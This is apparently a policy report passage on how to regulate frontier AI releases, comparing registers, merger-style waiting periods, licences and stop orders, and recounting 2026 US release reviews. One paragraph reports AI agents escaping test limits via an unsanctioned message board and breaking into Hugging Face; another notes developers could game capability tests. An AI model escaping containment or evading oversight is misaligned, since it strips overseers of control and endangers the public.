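> A developer is registered when it submits the information listed in this section. The office shall issue a receipt automatically. The office may notify the developer once, within ten working days, of any listed item that is missing. The developer remains registered if it supplies the item within 20 working days. The office may not refuse or delay registration because of the content of a complete filing.

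Under the first sentence, a developer can enter the market once it files, so a slow office cannot hold up a launch. The closed list stops officials from adding requirements of their own, though the legislature will have to amend it as the technology changes. If that is too slow, the statute could let the office add items by regulation after public comment, with six months' notice. The office can request missing items only once, which prevents the three rounds of requests that cost Dunmore a quarter of its cash.

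These terms let a company with a dangerous model register as quickly as any other. If legislators want officials to be able to stop it, they should write that power separately and say which models it covers. The EU's chemicals law, REACH, does this. According to McKernon and colleagues, suppliers register every substance they make or import above one tonne a year, and only substances of high concern need special authorisation. Legislators could treat suspension in the same way, with listed grounds, a written reason on the day of the suspension, and a hearing soon enough for a challenger with one product to survive the wait, say within two weeks.

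## Adding a waiting period: merger notification as a model

A register that admits everyone gives officials no time to examine a model before people start using it. A waiting period gives them that time without giving them a veto, and American merger law has used one since the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR). Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and then wait, normally for 30 days. After that they may merge, and the government has to sue if it wants to stop them.

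Before 1976, rivals often merged quickly and quietly, then dragged out the litigation. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, describes the case of El Paso Natural Gas, which bought its only potential rival in a market. The government's challenge lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reviews mergers jointly with the Justice Department. According to its *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, winning such a case often achieved little, because legal principles frequently kept courts from breaking up the merged company.

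### The procedure

Deals below $133.9 million need no filing in 2026, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Approves Revised HSR Filing Thresholds and Filing Fees* (2026). For deals between that figure and $535.5 million, the companies must file only if one has sales or assets of at least $26.8 million and the other at least $267.8 million. Above $535.5 million, the companies' size doesn't matter.

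The filing fee rises with the price of the deal. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Trade Commission Announces 2026 HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees* lists fees from $35,000 for deals under $189.6 million to $2.46 million for deals of $5.869 billion or more. The fee is about 0.03% of the price for the smallest reportable deal and 0.04% for a deal of $5.869 billion.

The buyer and seller each send both agencies a form describing the deal, their businesses and their industry. A complete filing starts a waiting period of 30 days, or 15 for a cash tender offer or a bankruptcy sale. If the deal looks worth investigating, the agencies agree which of them will do so.

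The agencies can end the wait early if the companies ask. If the agencies let it run out, the companies may close the deal. This deemed clearance is weaker than approval because the government can still sue later.

If officials want more information, they must issue a *second request* for documents and data before the first waiting period ends. The companies must then wait until 30 days after both have substantially complied. The statute doesn't cap the total wait, which depends on how much the agency demands and how fast the companies answer.

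After that, the agency has to go to court or let the deal close. The FTC used to ask a federal judge for a temporary block while its in-house tribunal heard the main case. It now prefers to seek a permanent block directly from the federal court. Cooley's *FTC Court Win Blocks Henkel’s Acquisition of Liquid Nails* (2026) describes a win that the FTC sees as vindicating this approach. Even a temporary block can take months to get. In the FTC's 2023 case against the health-data company IQVIA, the judge ruled about five months after the complaint, according to WilmerHale's *The FTC’s Henkel/A-Paint Challenge* (2026).

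A company that broke the filing or waiting rules faced a fine of up to $53,088 a day in 2025, compared with $1,000 a day for failing to file under New York's AI register. The rules also forbid *gun jumping*, in which a buyer takes control before the wait is over. Three oil companies agreed to pay $5.6 million for gun jumping. *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the investment firm KKR, which the Justice Department accused of altering and withholding documents, faces a proposed penalty of $250 million.

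Companies and officials disagree about what a complete filing should contain. In February 2025 the FTC replaced its nearly 50-year-old form with one that required more documents and written explanations upfront, so that staff could screen deals within the first 30 days. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had already sued, arguing that the FTC had exceeded its authority and failed to justify the burden on companies, according to Katten's *FTC Reverts to Prior HSR Form After Fifth Circuit Denies Stay*. Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Issues Administrative Stay of Vacatur of New HSR Form* reports that a federal judge in Texas agreed on both points on 12 February 2026.

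In March the appeals court refused to keep the new form in force during the FTC's appeal. The old form is back, though companies may still use the new one, as Bromley, English and Todaro (2026) explain in *FTC Reverts to Old HSR Form After Fifth Circuit Denial*. The FTC has since asked for public comments and may write a third version. The dispute is another reason to specify in the statute what an AI filing must contain.

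### How many deals officials hold for longer

| Fiscal year 2025 | Deals | Share of eligible deals |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 2,006 | |
| Eligible for a second request | 1,944 | 100% |
| Initial investigation | 189 | 9.7% |
| Second request | 41 | 2.1% |

About 98% of eligible deals therefore received no second request. Over the past decade, the share that received one ranged from 1.6% to 3.0%. The agencies took action against 18 deals in 2025, including two that nobody had reported under the Act. They sued over five and settled five, while companies abandoned four and restructured four. Robinson reports that filings have since risen to a preliminary count of 2,555 in fiscal 2026.

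An AI law that covers only the most capable models would probably hold up far more than 2% of releases, because those models are the equivalent of the largest mergers. In 2025, four of the 19 deals above $10 billion (21%) drew a second request, and officials investigated ten of the 19 at least briefly. None of the 61 deals below $150 million drew a second request.

Early termination is also hard to rely on. In fiscal 2016 the agencies granted 1,102 of 1,374 requests. From 2022 to 2024 they granted eight of 2,983, and in 2025 they granted 265 of 911. A challenger could reasonably have planned a launch around early termination in 2016, but not in most years since 2021. An AI statute could instead end the wait automatically under set conditions, for example when testers confirm that a model is no more dangerous than one already on sale.

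### What happened when Congress exempted smaller deals

An act of Congress raised the minimum size of a reportable deal from $15 million to $50 million in 2001. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used the change to measure what notification had achieved. The study compared newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to report. Within each group, it compared mergers between companies in the same industry, which are more likely to harm competition, with all other mergers. If companies had been avoiding harmful deals because they expected a review, same-industry mergers should have risen after 2001 among the newly exempt deals and nowhere else.

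The sample covered more than 57,000 mergers between 1994 and 2011. Wollmann notes in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* that notifications fell by 70% and investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018) estimates an increase of 324 same-industry mergers a year. The estimate barely changed when the analysis excluded either deals above $150 million, which might be a poor comparison group, or software companies, which accounted for about a tenth of the exempt same-industry deals.

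Stapp accepts that the rule changed how companies behaved but doubts that the extra mergers did any harm. The industry categories were often much wider than real markets, so two companies in the same category might not compete. Some companies may have bought smaller targets simply because they no longer had to file the paperwork. The agencies blocked few mergers in either period, an average of 13 a year before the change and nine a year after. A later study, *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, also links the change to more same-industry deals, but it finds a shift toward larger ones. Small deals escaping notice would not obviously explain that shift.

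Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger*, a study of American dialysis clinics, answers part of this objection because it measures harm to patients. Medicare sets most dialysis prices, so clinics compete on quality. The study covers about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017, roughly half of them reportable. When a reported purchase would have created a highly concentrated local market, the FTC made the buyer sell the clinic in up to nearly 90% of cases. It almost never did so for exempt purchases, even when they created a local monopoly. After exempt purchases that greatly increased concentration, patient survival fell by two percentage points, from 86%.

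Wollmann estimates that reporting every dialysis deal would have produced $2.1 billion in benefits for $10 million in public spending. The $10 million excludes the companies' filing costs, which are the costs that matter most to a small AI developer.

Merger notification shows that officials seldom act on events nobody reports to them, and that the prospect of review changes what companies attempt. But merger review deters because some mergers are illegal, and a company that expects to lose in court doesn't propose the deal. American federal law has no general ban on releasing a dangerous AI model, so a waiting period alone would delay a reckless developer by 30 days and leave it with little to fear afterwards. A legislature that adopts the waiting period also has to write a prohibition that officials can enforce in court.

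### Dunmore's launch under a 30-day rule

The waiting period should start when a developer files complete information about the model it intends to release and gives the government's testers working access to it. If Dunmore filed when its model was only half-trained, it would save time, but officials would be testing something different from what customers later received. After filing, further training that makes the model more capable should restart the waiting period, but small repairs shouldn't.

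A complete file would cover the computing power used in training, the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards, the security around the weights, and whether the company plans to host the model or publish it. The file can be fairly short if AI testers have good access to the model, because they can try it themselves, while merger officials depend on documents because they can't try out a merger in advance.

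Officials should be able to extend the wait once, in writing, by naming the capability or safeguard that worries them and the evidence that would settle the question. They would then have 30 days from the developer's answer. Copying the open-ended second request would be a mistake, because Dunmore can't spend months producing documents as a large merging company can.

If officials still object, the government has to sue and prove that the release would break the law. Dunmore could publish its weights minutes after the waiting period ends, so the government would need a judge to temporarily block the release before then.

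Suppose Dunmore files on 1 May, when it still has eleven months of cash. If officials do nothing, the wait ends on 31 May and it launches on 1 June as planned. If they have doubts, the calendar might look like this:

| Date | What happens | What it means for Dunmore |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Dunmore files and gets an automatic receipt | It may not release the model |
| 28 May | Officials ask for more tests of whether the model helps people make pathogens | The 1 June launch is off |
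| 18 June | Dunmore sends the results | The last 30 days begin |
| 18 July | The period ends without a lawsuit | It may launch on 19 July, 48 days late |

If the government sued on 16 July and the judge took as long as in the IQVIA case, the ruling would come in mid-December. Dunmore would then have about three and a half months of cash left and still no sales, so the delay could put it out of business even if the government lost. The statute should therefore set deadlines for the court too, say 14 days for a temporary order and 60 days for a ruling. These deadlines are much shorter than merger litigation allows, and the government would have to prepare its case before filing.

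Selling early access during the waiting period would be the AI equivalent of gun jumping. The statute should also specify whether Dunmore's own staff may use the model then, since internal use has its own risks.

### OpenAI's version, without the court

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal AI law that includes an evaluation with a deadline. The evaluation would become mandatory once the government had the staff to carry it out, whereas the executive order of June 2026 made early access of up to 30 days voluntary. Khan (2026) reviewed the blueprint provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

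The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would test the abilities and safeguards of each of the most capable models before its public release and recommend changes. It could neither approve nor block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. Congress would set the deadline, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

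OpenAI's plan is weaker than merger review. When a merger's waiting period ends, the government can still ask a judge to stop the deal, but under the plan a developer could read an alarming evaluation, publish it, and release the model the same day. Khan calls the arrangement "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement" (a red team is a group that tries to make a system fail). Developers would still be liable for severe harm, but Khan points out that a lawsuit after a catastrophe doesn't undo it.

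Disclosure would still put some pressure on developers. A hospital or a bank would hesitate to buy a model that federal testers had just described as unsafe, and a jury could later read the same report. Disclosure would do less to restrain a developer that gives its weights away and has no customers to lose. OpenAI's reason for withholding a veto is also reasonable, since a veto would let a single government office decide who may release a model. Merger law largely avoids that problem by leaving the decision to a judge, and Congress could add that step to OpenAI's plan without turning CAISI into a licensing body.

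The deadline is meant to protect developers from slow reviews, but another part of the blueprint partly removes that protection for challengers. It would bar federal agencies from using frontier models that lack a recognised safety evaluation. If the deadline passed before CAISI tested Dunmore's model, Dunmore could sell to the public but not to the government, while incumbents whose models CAISI had tested could sell to both. Khan warns that the rule could amount to telling agencies to buy from a short list of incumbents. Congress could fix this by letting agencies buy a model whose evaluation is late through no fault of the developer, at least for non-sensitive uses.

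Eight days after OpenAI published its proposal, Anthropic published a stricter one, modelled on aviation regulation, that would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

### How far the analogy holds

Officials who overlook a bad merger can still sue later, though it may be difficult, but no lawsuit can retrieve a model's published weights. This difference strengthens the case for a waiting period and weakens the case for deemed clearance.

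One reply is to let silence count as permission to host a model but not to publish its weights. That would amount to a licence for open-weight models, and it would hurt challengers that publish weights to win users. A gentler rule would let Dunmore host its model from 1 June and publish the weights from 31 July unless the government sued first. Sixty days of ordinary use would show officials things that 30 days of testing had missed. Someone could still get dangerous instructions from the hosted model, but the company could then withdraw it to stop others from doing the same.

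Merger officials also have better standards to work with. The Clayton Act, which HSR amended, dates from 1914, and courts have spent a century deciding when a merger "may substantially lessen competition". Officials can begin with a simple measure of concentration, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' market shares. A merger of two companies raises the index by twice the product of their shares. In a market of ten equal companies, a merger of two adds 2 × 10 × 10 = 200 points. In a market of three, it adds about 2,200. In the dialysis study, the chance that the FTC would intervene in a reported deal rose steeply with the size of this increase.

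AI testers have no comparable figure. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or an AI's ability to improve its successors, two of the dangers OpenAI wants CAISI to assess. A judge asked to block a model on those grounds would have little basis for a decision. Congress could begin with narrower prohibitions, such as releasing a model that gives a novice working instructions for a biological weapon, and add others as the tests improve. Judges developed much of merger law case by case and could do the same for AI, though the first few developers in court would bear the burden of the uncertainty.

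Understaffing is the more immediate problem. If the evaluator is too busy to read a filing before the deadline, the developer can proceed without review. The merger figures suggest that this can happen even at experienced agencies. Reported deals rose from 1,637 in fiscal 2020 to 3,520 in 2021, but second requests rose only from 48 to 66. The share of deals that received one fell from 3.0% to 1.9%, then to 1.6% the next year, the lowest of the decade. The additional deals may have been harmless, but a shortage of staff would produce the same pattern.

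Khan proposes either matching the evaluator's funding to its workload or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. A draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, and Khan expects the main difficulty to be hiring experts, because AI companies can pay them more. The workload may be manageable. If five developers each released six covered models a year, and each evaluation took four people one month, the office would need ten full-time testers. Khan argues that with so few developers, the government could do the testing itself instead of certifying private firms.

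When the office has too few staff to finish testing on time, an extension spares the public the risk of an untested model but makes the developer bear the delay. Dunmore could probably survive one automatic extension of 15 days, which would use up about half a month of its cash, but repeated extensions would turn the scheme into a licence. The statute should allow only one extension and require the office to publish how often it needs one. Officials should also test the riskiest models first, whatever order they arrived in, so that any left untested when time runs out are the least likely to do harm.

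## Designing a case-by-case licence

If officials miss their deadline, a developer that needs a licence must keep waiting, whereas one subject only to a waiting period can proceed when the period ends. A slow or vague licensing procedure therefore delays developers.

### What the authority can know at each stage

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes separate licences for the data centre, the training run and the release. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A drafter could also require a licence for the company as a whole, or for its internal use of a model.

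| Licence | What the authority can examine | What nobody knows yet |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Owners, staff, finances, security, safety procedures | What its next model will be like |
| Training run | Planned computing power, the data centre, tests of earlier models | What the new model will be able to do |
| Internal use | The trained model, who may use it, which systems it can reach | How it behaves over months of real work |
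| Release | The final model, its safeguards, whether the company will host or publish it | What millions of users will try |

A company licence can easily fail to cover the companies it should. In 2023 Senators Warren and Graham proposed licensing "dominant" platforms, defined by their users and sales. Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a licence based on market power would not have covered it.

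A training licence mostly guards against theft. Smith notes that a release licence could instead set conditions on how the company trained the model. That would be the worst arrangement for Dunmore, which might spend most of its money on training and then learn that its data centre disqualified it. If officials approve the security plan before training, they should have to stand by that approval later.

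The case for covering internal use became stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. According to *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of the House of Commons science committee, several agents escaped their test limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. A release licence wouldn't have applied. An internal-use licence might not have applied either, because the law would have to let developers test a model before officials could judge it. Rules for containing a model during tests therefore belong in the training licence.

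Developers also use their models to build the next ones. In a transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the British prime minister quotes a letter in which the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body, wrote that there is evidence this is speeding up development. A government worried about that can't wait until a developer applies to release a model.

### An application from filing to renewal

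Suppose Dunmore needs a licence to release its model and the authority has 60 days to decide. Dunmore applies on 1 May, when it has enough cash to last eleven months.

The applicant has to argue in its file that the model is safe enough and support the argument with evidence. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect an applicant to provide extensive testing, analysis and threat modelling (working out who might misuse the model and how). The file should also cover security and the plan for monitoring customers. Officials then look for weak claims and missing experiments. As with a register, the law should allow them only one round of written questions.

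Next, officials test the model themselves. Smith wants tests at regular intervals during training, before release, and continuously afterwards. Earlier tests would give officials a head start in May, but each round would take Dunmore's engineers away from their work.

The authority can also attach conditions instead of refusing a licence. It might let Dunmore host the model but not publish the weights, or require the company to monitor users' prompts and the model's responses. These conditions should come from a published list, because a company that is running out of money will accept almost anything if officials negotiate privately.

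Officials must give their decision, with written reasons, by 30 June. If they haven't finished by then, approving the application automatically would turn the licence back into a waiting period, while an open-ended extension could ruin Dunmore. As a compromise, they could grant a provisional licence to serve, say, 50 business customers whose identities the company has checked. That would bring in some revenue and keep the model away from anonymous users.

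Deadlines can shorten reviews but may also make them less rigorous. Guha and colleagues note that the FDA's median review time for new drugs was 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, and that by 2018 a standard application took 10.1 months. Researchers found that the agency may have saved some of this time by relying on weaker evidence.

If the authority refuses, Dunmore needs an appeal body that can decide quickly and grant the licence itself. If Dunmore won its appeal on 30 July but the appeal body could only send the case back for another 60-day review, the new decision would arrive on 28 September, when Dunmore would have about six months of cash left.

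Renewal is harder for AI than for most products because developers keep changing their models. Guha and colleagues ask when an update is substantial enough to need a new application. If Dunmore updates its model every month and each review takes two months, about two updates will always be waiting, and repairs to safety faults will have to wait too. The authority could approve some changes in advance, as American regulators have begun to do for medical devices. Bug fixes and cheaper ways of running the model could go ahead, while an update that raised the model's score on a test of dangerous abilities by more than a set amount would need a new review.

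### Three kinds of test

Under a *fixed checklist*, the regulator checks whether the applicant has taken specific precautions, such as encrypting the weights, hiring outside testers and appointing someone to handle incidents. Dunmore could check most of this itself before filing, and two officials reading the same file should reach the same answer. But a company can complete every item and still have a dangerous model, because the list doesn't cover what the model can do.

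A *measured capability limit* addresses the danger directly. Guha and colleagues showed in 2023 that browsing Wikipedia gave much the same pointers towards a pandemic virus as chatbots had given students in an experiment. A sensible limit would therefore be based on how much a model adds to what people can already find.

Suppose the law refuses a licence if a model raises novices' success at a harmless stand-in for a weapons task by more than ten percentage points. Testers give 50 novices a search engine and another 50 a search engine and Dunmore's model. Five people in the first group succeed and twelve in the second, an increase of 14 points, from 10% to 24%. With groups this small, the margin of error is also about 14 points, so the true increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly three times the permitted amount.

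The result then depends on who bears the burden of proof. Dunmore fails if it must show that its model is below the limit, but passes on the same data if the government must show that the model is above it. Recruiting 400 people for each group would cut the margin to about five points, at a cost that would be minor for an incumbent.

Developers can also game a numerical limit. They might train the model to refuse the questions they expect in the test while it still answers similar ones, or keep its abilities just below the limit and improve them after approval. Keeping the questions secret and changing them makes this harder, but it also makes it harder for honest applicants to know whether they will pass.

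Tests also go out of date. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports AISI's finding that two OpenAI tools beat its hardest hacking test in five hours. If every new frontier model can do that, the test no longer shows which models are more dangerous. A regulator that based licences on it would refuse all of them or, if it dropped the limit, none.

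A *broad standard* can cover dangers that nobody thought to list. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* describes one in the FRONTIER Act bill, under which risk mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Licensed private verifiers would apply this standard when they assess the largest developers. The bill doesn't make meeting it a condition of release, but a licensing law could.

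Suppose a model would bring $5 billion in benefits but might contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the chance of disaster is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $1 billion, which is less than the benefits, so the model would get a licence. If the chance is one in 100, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model would be refused. Nobody can yet estimate the risk precisely enough to tell which figure is right, so the decision would depend on which guess the official preferred.

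This standard also favours incumbents. A company with 500 million users can claim enormous expected benefits, while Dunmore has no users. Yet a single terrorist could cause a disaster with either company's model. The regulator could therefore license the incumbent's model and refuse Dunmore's, even if the two were equally dangerous.

The best arrangement probably combines a capability test, a checklist and a broad standard. If a model tested clearly below the capability limit, its developer would get a licence after completing the checklist. Officials would apply the broad standard only to models near or above the limit, and would give written reasons for each decision. They would still have to update the limit often.

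### Why experienced applicants do better

Under a broad standard, the authority's past decisions determine much of what an applicant must show. An incumbent making its sixth application knows which experiments officials asked for last time and which arguments persuaded them. It may also employ someone who used to work at the authority. Dunmore has only the statute and the guidance, and may use up its one round of questions on something every incumbent knew to include.

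The authority can reduce this advantage by publishing an example of a successful application, along with its decisions, with dangerous details removed. Incumbents would object that such an example reveals trade secrets, and the authority would have to withhold some of it. The authority could also meet first-time applicants before they apply, and publish any general advice it gives them.

Fixed tests give experienced applicants less of an advantage, but incumbents may help to write them. For example, a requirement for a security team of 50 might match what the largest companies already do, but Dunmore has only 80 staff in total.

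Guha and colleagues consider licensing particularly prone to capture. They cite research linking lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state licenses health occupations. Conflicts of interest are already appearing in AI. In its letter, the science committee objected to the plan of Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, to keep chairing ARIA, a public research funder, while taking a senior role at Anthropic. The committee called this a clear conflict of interest. ARIA doesn't issue licences, but a licensing authority could face the same problem.

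Licensing can still improve safety. Guha and colleagues also cite studies in which care improved after states began to license previously unregulated health occupations. Other evidence suggests that tightening the requirements brings smaller and smaller gains. A licensing law should therefore begin with a few demanding requirements, and officials should have to justify each addition.

### What has changed since 2023

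Guha and colleagues thought it might be nearly impossible for licensing to reduce the risks from foundation models. One obstacle was the lack of agreed standards. They also expected smaller models to keep catching up with larger ones, so a compute threshold would miss some capable models, while a lower threshold could bring the authority more applications than it could handle. Finally, they expected developers abroad to evade the rules.

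Governments have gained experience of testing since Smith wrote in January 2024, when the science of evaluation was "very much in its infancy". AISI, founded in 2023, now tests frontier models itself, and it got its hacking result by observing what the tools could do, without relying on the developer's description. Officials no longer have to judge an application from documents alone, at least for hacking.

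There is still no agreement on how much danger is acceptable. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for British MPs, describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. *Guardrails for growth*, a report published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps, the first of which is the lack of definitions of acceptable harm. AISI can find that a model is good at hacking, but no British law sets a level of hacking ability above which a model may not be sold.

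Evasion is also still a problem. The committee notes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction, and that Chinese companies increasingly publish open weights. While a British company waited for a licence, anyone in Britain could already download its competitors' models.

### What American law allows

An American licence needs an act of Congress. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency that wants to regulate something of great economic or political importance must point to clear authority in a statute. The Court used the doctrine in 2022 to reject a federal plan to move electricity generation away from coal. In 2024 it stopped courts from deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the power to license frontier models in general.

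*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo written while President Biden's AI order was in force, reaches the same conclusion after examining the alternatives. In theory, the Defense Production Act would let the president ration AI chips and supply only companies that met licence conditions, but no president has used that rationing power since the Cold War. Export controls can require a licence to send software abroad, but they generally don't cover openly published software, so they couldn't stop a company from publishing its model weights. The release reviews that began in 2026 are formally voluntary, and a compulsory version would be easy to challenge without a new statute.

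Free speech is a less certain obstacle. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the training algorithms that people write and discuss, and the text that people produce with a model. They don't expect courts to protect the weights, which are instructions for a machine. The Supreme Court has not decided any of these questions, so they advise lawmakers to assume a high level of protection.

If a court did treat models as speech, a licence would be a *prior restraint*, a government control imposed before publication. Such a licence can survive if it has four safeguards:

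- clear standards for approval
- a prompt decision
- review by a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

A careful drafter would include all four safeguards. They are unnecessary if the rule is neutral about content, but a test of whether a model explains how to make a pathogen depends on what the model writes.

These safeguards would change the licence considerably. The fourth would move the burden of proof from the applicant to the government, which would save Dunmore in the experiment with 100 novices and bring the licence close to merger review. The first is a problem for the standard that benefits must outweigh risks, because that standard is hardly clear.

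A rule based on content must also be narrow and serve a compelling public interest. Mark and Scher think preventing AI-assisted biological weapons could qualify as such an interest. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack. Some judges may find the danger of losing control of an AI system too abstract by comparison.

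*Due process*, the constitutional right to fair procedure, causes fewer difficulties. Mark and Scher advise Congress to specify what a developer is entitled to and when. If Dunmore gains a protected interest only when it receives its licence, it will have a stronger claim to a hearing before losing the licence than before being refused one. Refusal is the bigger risk for a challenger, but Congress can give applicants a hearing anyway.

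Ordinary American rulemaking may be too slow for capability limits. A major rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days in public comment, and another 90 days in a second review. These steps can take 210 to 240 days in total, or 360 if a complex rule needs 180 days of comment, not counting the time to write the rule. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the AI agency from White House review. The exemption seems right for updates to a test, but the agency should keep at least a short comment period, because commenting is one of the cheapest ways for a new entrant to object to a rule that incumbents like.

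Courts can also strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. The agency must apply its criteria consistently, so Dunmore would have an argument against a refusal if the agency had already approved a similar model from an incumbent.

### Letting models out and keeping a power to stop them

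A government can instead let developers release models without permission and issue stop orders against the dangerous ones. Suppose companies release 20 frontier models a year, and one is too dangerous. A licence with a 60-day review would delay all 20, while a stop order would affect only the dangerous one. But people could use that model until officials noticed the danger.

According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the FRONTIER Act bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the training, internal use or release of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding and would expire after 45 days. Before issuing one, the Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would need a full written finding and would last 90 days.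 The Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

Every order would have to state what the developer must do to have it lifted, and Congress would receive a copy. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and then take the case to the federal district court in Washington. The bill would also bar federal officials from using any other power to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so they couldn't avoid these protections by using a vaguer law.

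Even so, an order could be very expensive for a challenger. If the Secretary stopped Dunmore's model on its launch day, 1 June, the provisional order would run until 16 July and a final order until 14 October, leaving Dunmore with about five and a half months of cash. One renewal would extend the order to 12 January and leave about two and a half months of cash. Dunmore could not afford to ignore the order, because the fine could reach $10 million per violation per day, as much as it spends in two months. "Fast" should therefore mean a fixed number of days, and 14 would be reasonable.

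The stop power also depends on somebody noticing the danger. The bill would require private verifiers to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. But a developer would need a verifier only if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. At its current rate, Dunmore would spend $180 million in that time, so it would be exempt. The exemption would save it a large expense, but officials might not learn that a Dunmore model is dangerous until they receive an incident report. A short government test before release would cover this gap, and the stop power would let officials act on what they learn during the waiting period.

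A stop order cannot recall published weights. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treats irreversible release as a separate gap that needs stronger safeguards. A government that relied on stop orders for hosted models could still require developers to get permission before publishing the weights of a model that passed a capability limit.

The committee also found that Britain doesn't require evidence of safety before a model is released and has no power to restrict or halt one. AISI isn't a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation, so there is no guarantee that it will see a model before release or that a company will act if AISI disagrees with its safety assessment. The committee recommends filling both gaps, along with the other eight, and adding a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

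Ministers have sent mixed signals. In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the committee that the government was still considering "the full range of potential interventions". On 30 November the prime minister told MPs that the day should mark the start of a new conversation about AI. But on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. In *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, Corbett (2026) reports Reynolds's view that domestic legislation can't slow the most advanced AI. Reynolds's main worry, according to Constantin, was that developers would respond by withholding their best models from Britain. Officials also feared that a new regulator could lose AISI its early access to American tools.

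The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Reynolds's objection is stronger against a licence than against a stop power, which puts little burden on developers until officials use it. A licence makes every developer do extra work before entering a medium-sized market, and some may launch elsewhere first. The EU has been able to restrict models since August, so any withdrawals from Europe would be early evidence for Reynolds's view. Challengers might be the first to leave, because a company with eleven months of cash can't afford many separate applications.

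## What happens when the approval criteria are unpublished: US release reviews in 2026

In June and July 2026 the US government kept the newest models of Anthropic and OpenAI from most customers for 13 to 19 days, although no American law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Officials say their reviews are voluntary, but critics on the left and the right call them licensing. Because the administration hasn't published its rules, developers have to learn them from officials, which is easier for some companies than for others.

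### From the May draft to the August framework

In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reports that in early May the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The White House also drafted an executive order with a 90-day review before release, but President Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May because he worried that the order would weaken America's lead. The Next Web describes the review as mandatory. Tech Policy Press, which quotes the draft, reports that the review was voluntary and that the order ruled out licensing, even though some officials had publicly compared their plan to an "FDA for AI".

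On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for *covered frontier models*. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are covered. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose *trusted partners*, the organisations that get the model early.

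The 30 days run until the developer releases the model to its trusted partners, not until its public release, and the order doesn't limit how long only the partners may have it. The disclaimer of licensing in section 3(c) only bars anyone from reading that section as authority for a mandatory licence. Section 5(a) leaves the agencies' other legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

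On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners working on cyber defence. Officials had tried to persuade Anthropic to hold the models back, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, which cites an official quoted by Axios.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. In a lawsuit seeking the government's rules, the nonprofit Protect Democracy (2026) alleges that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and that officials had never used this authority on an AI model before.

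Two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request before a model's release. OpenAI launched a preview on 26 June for about 20 companies that the government had approved. On the same day, officials let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations. They lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had the government's approval for a broad launch the next day.

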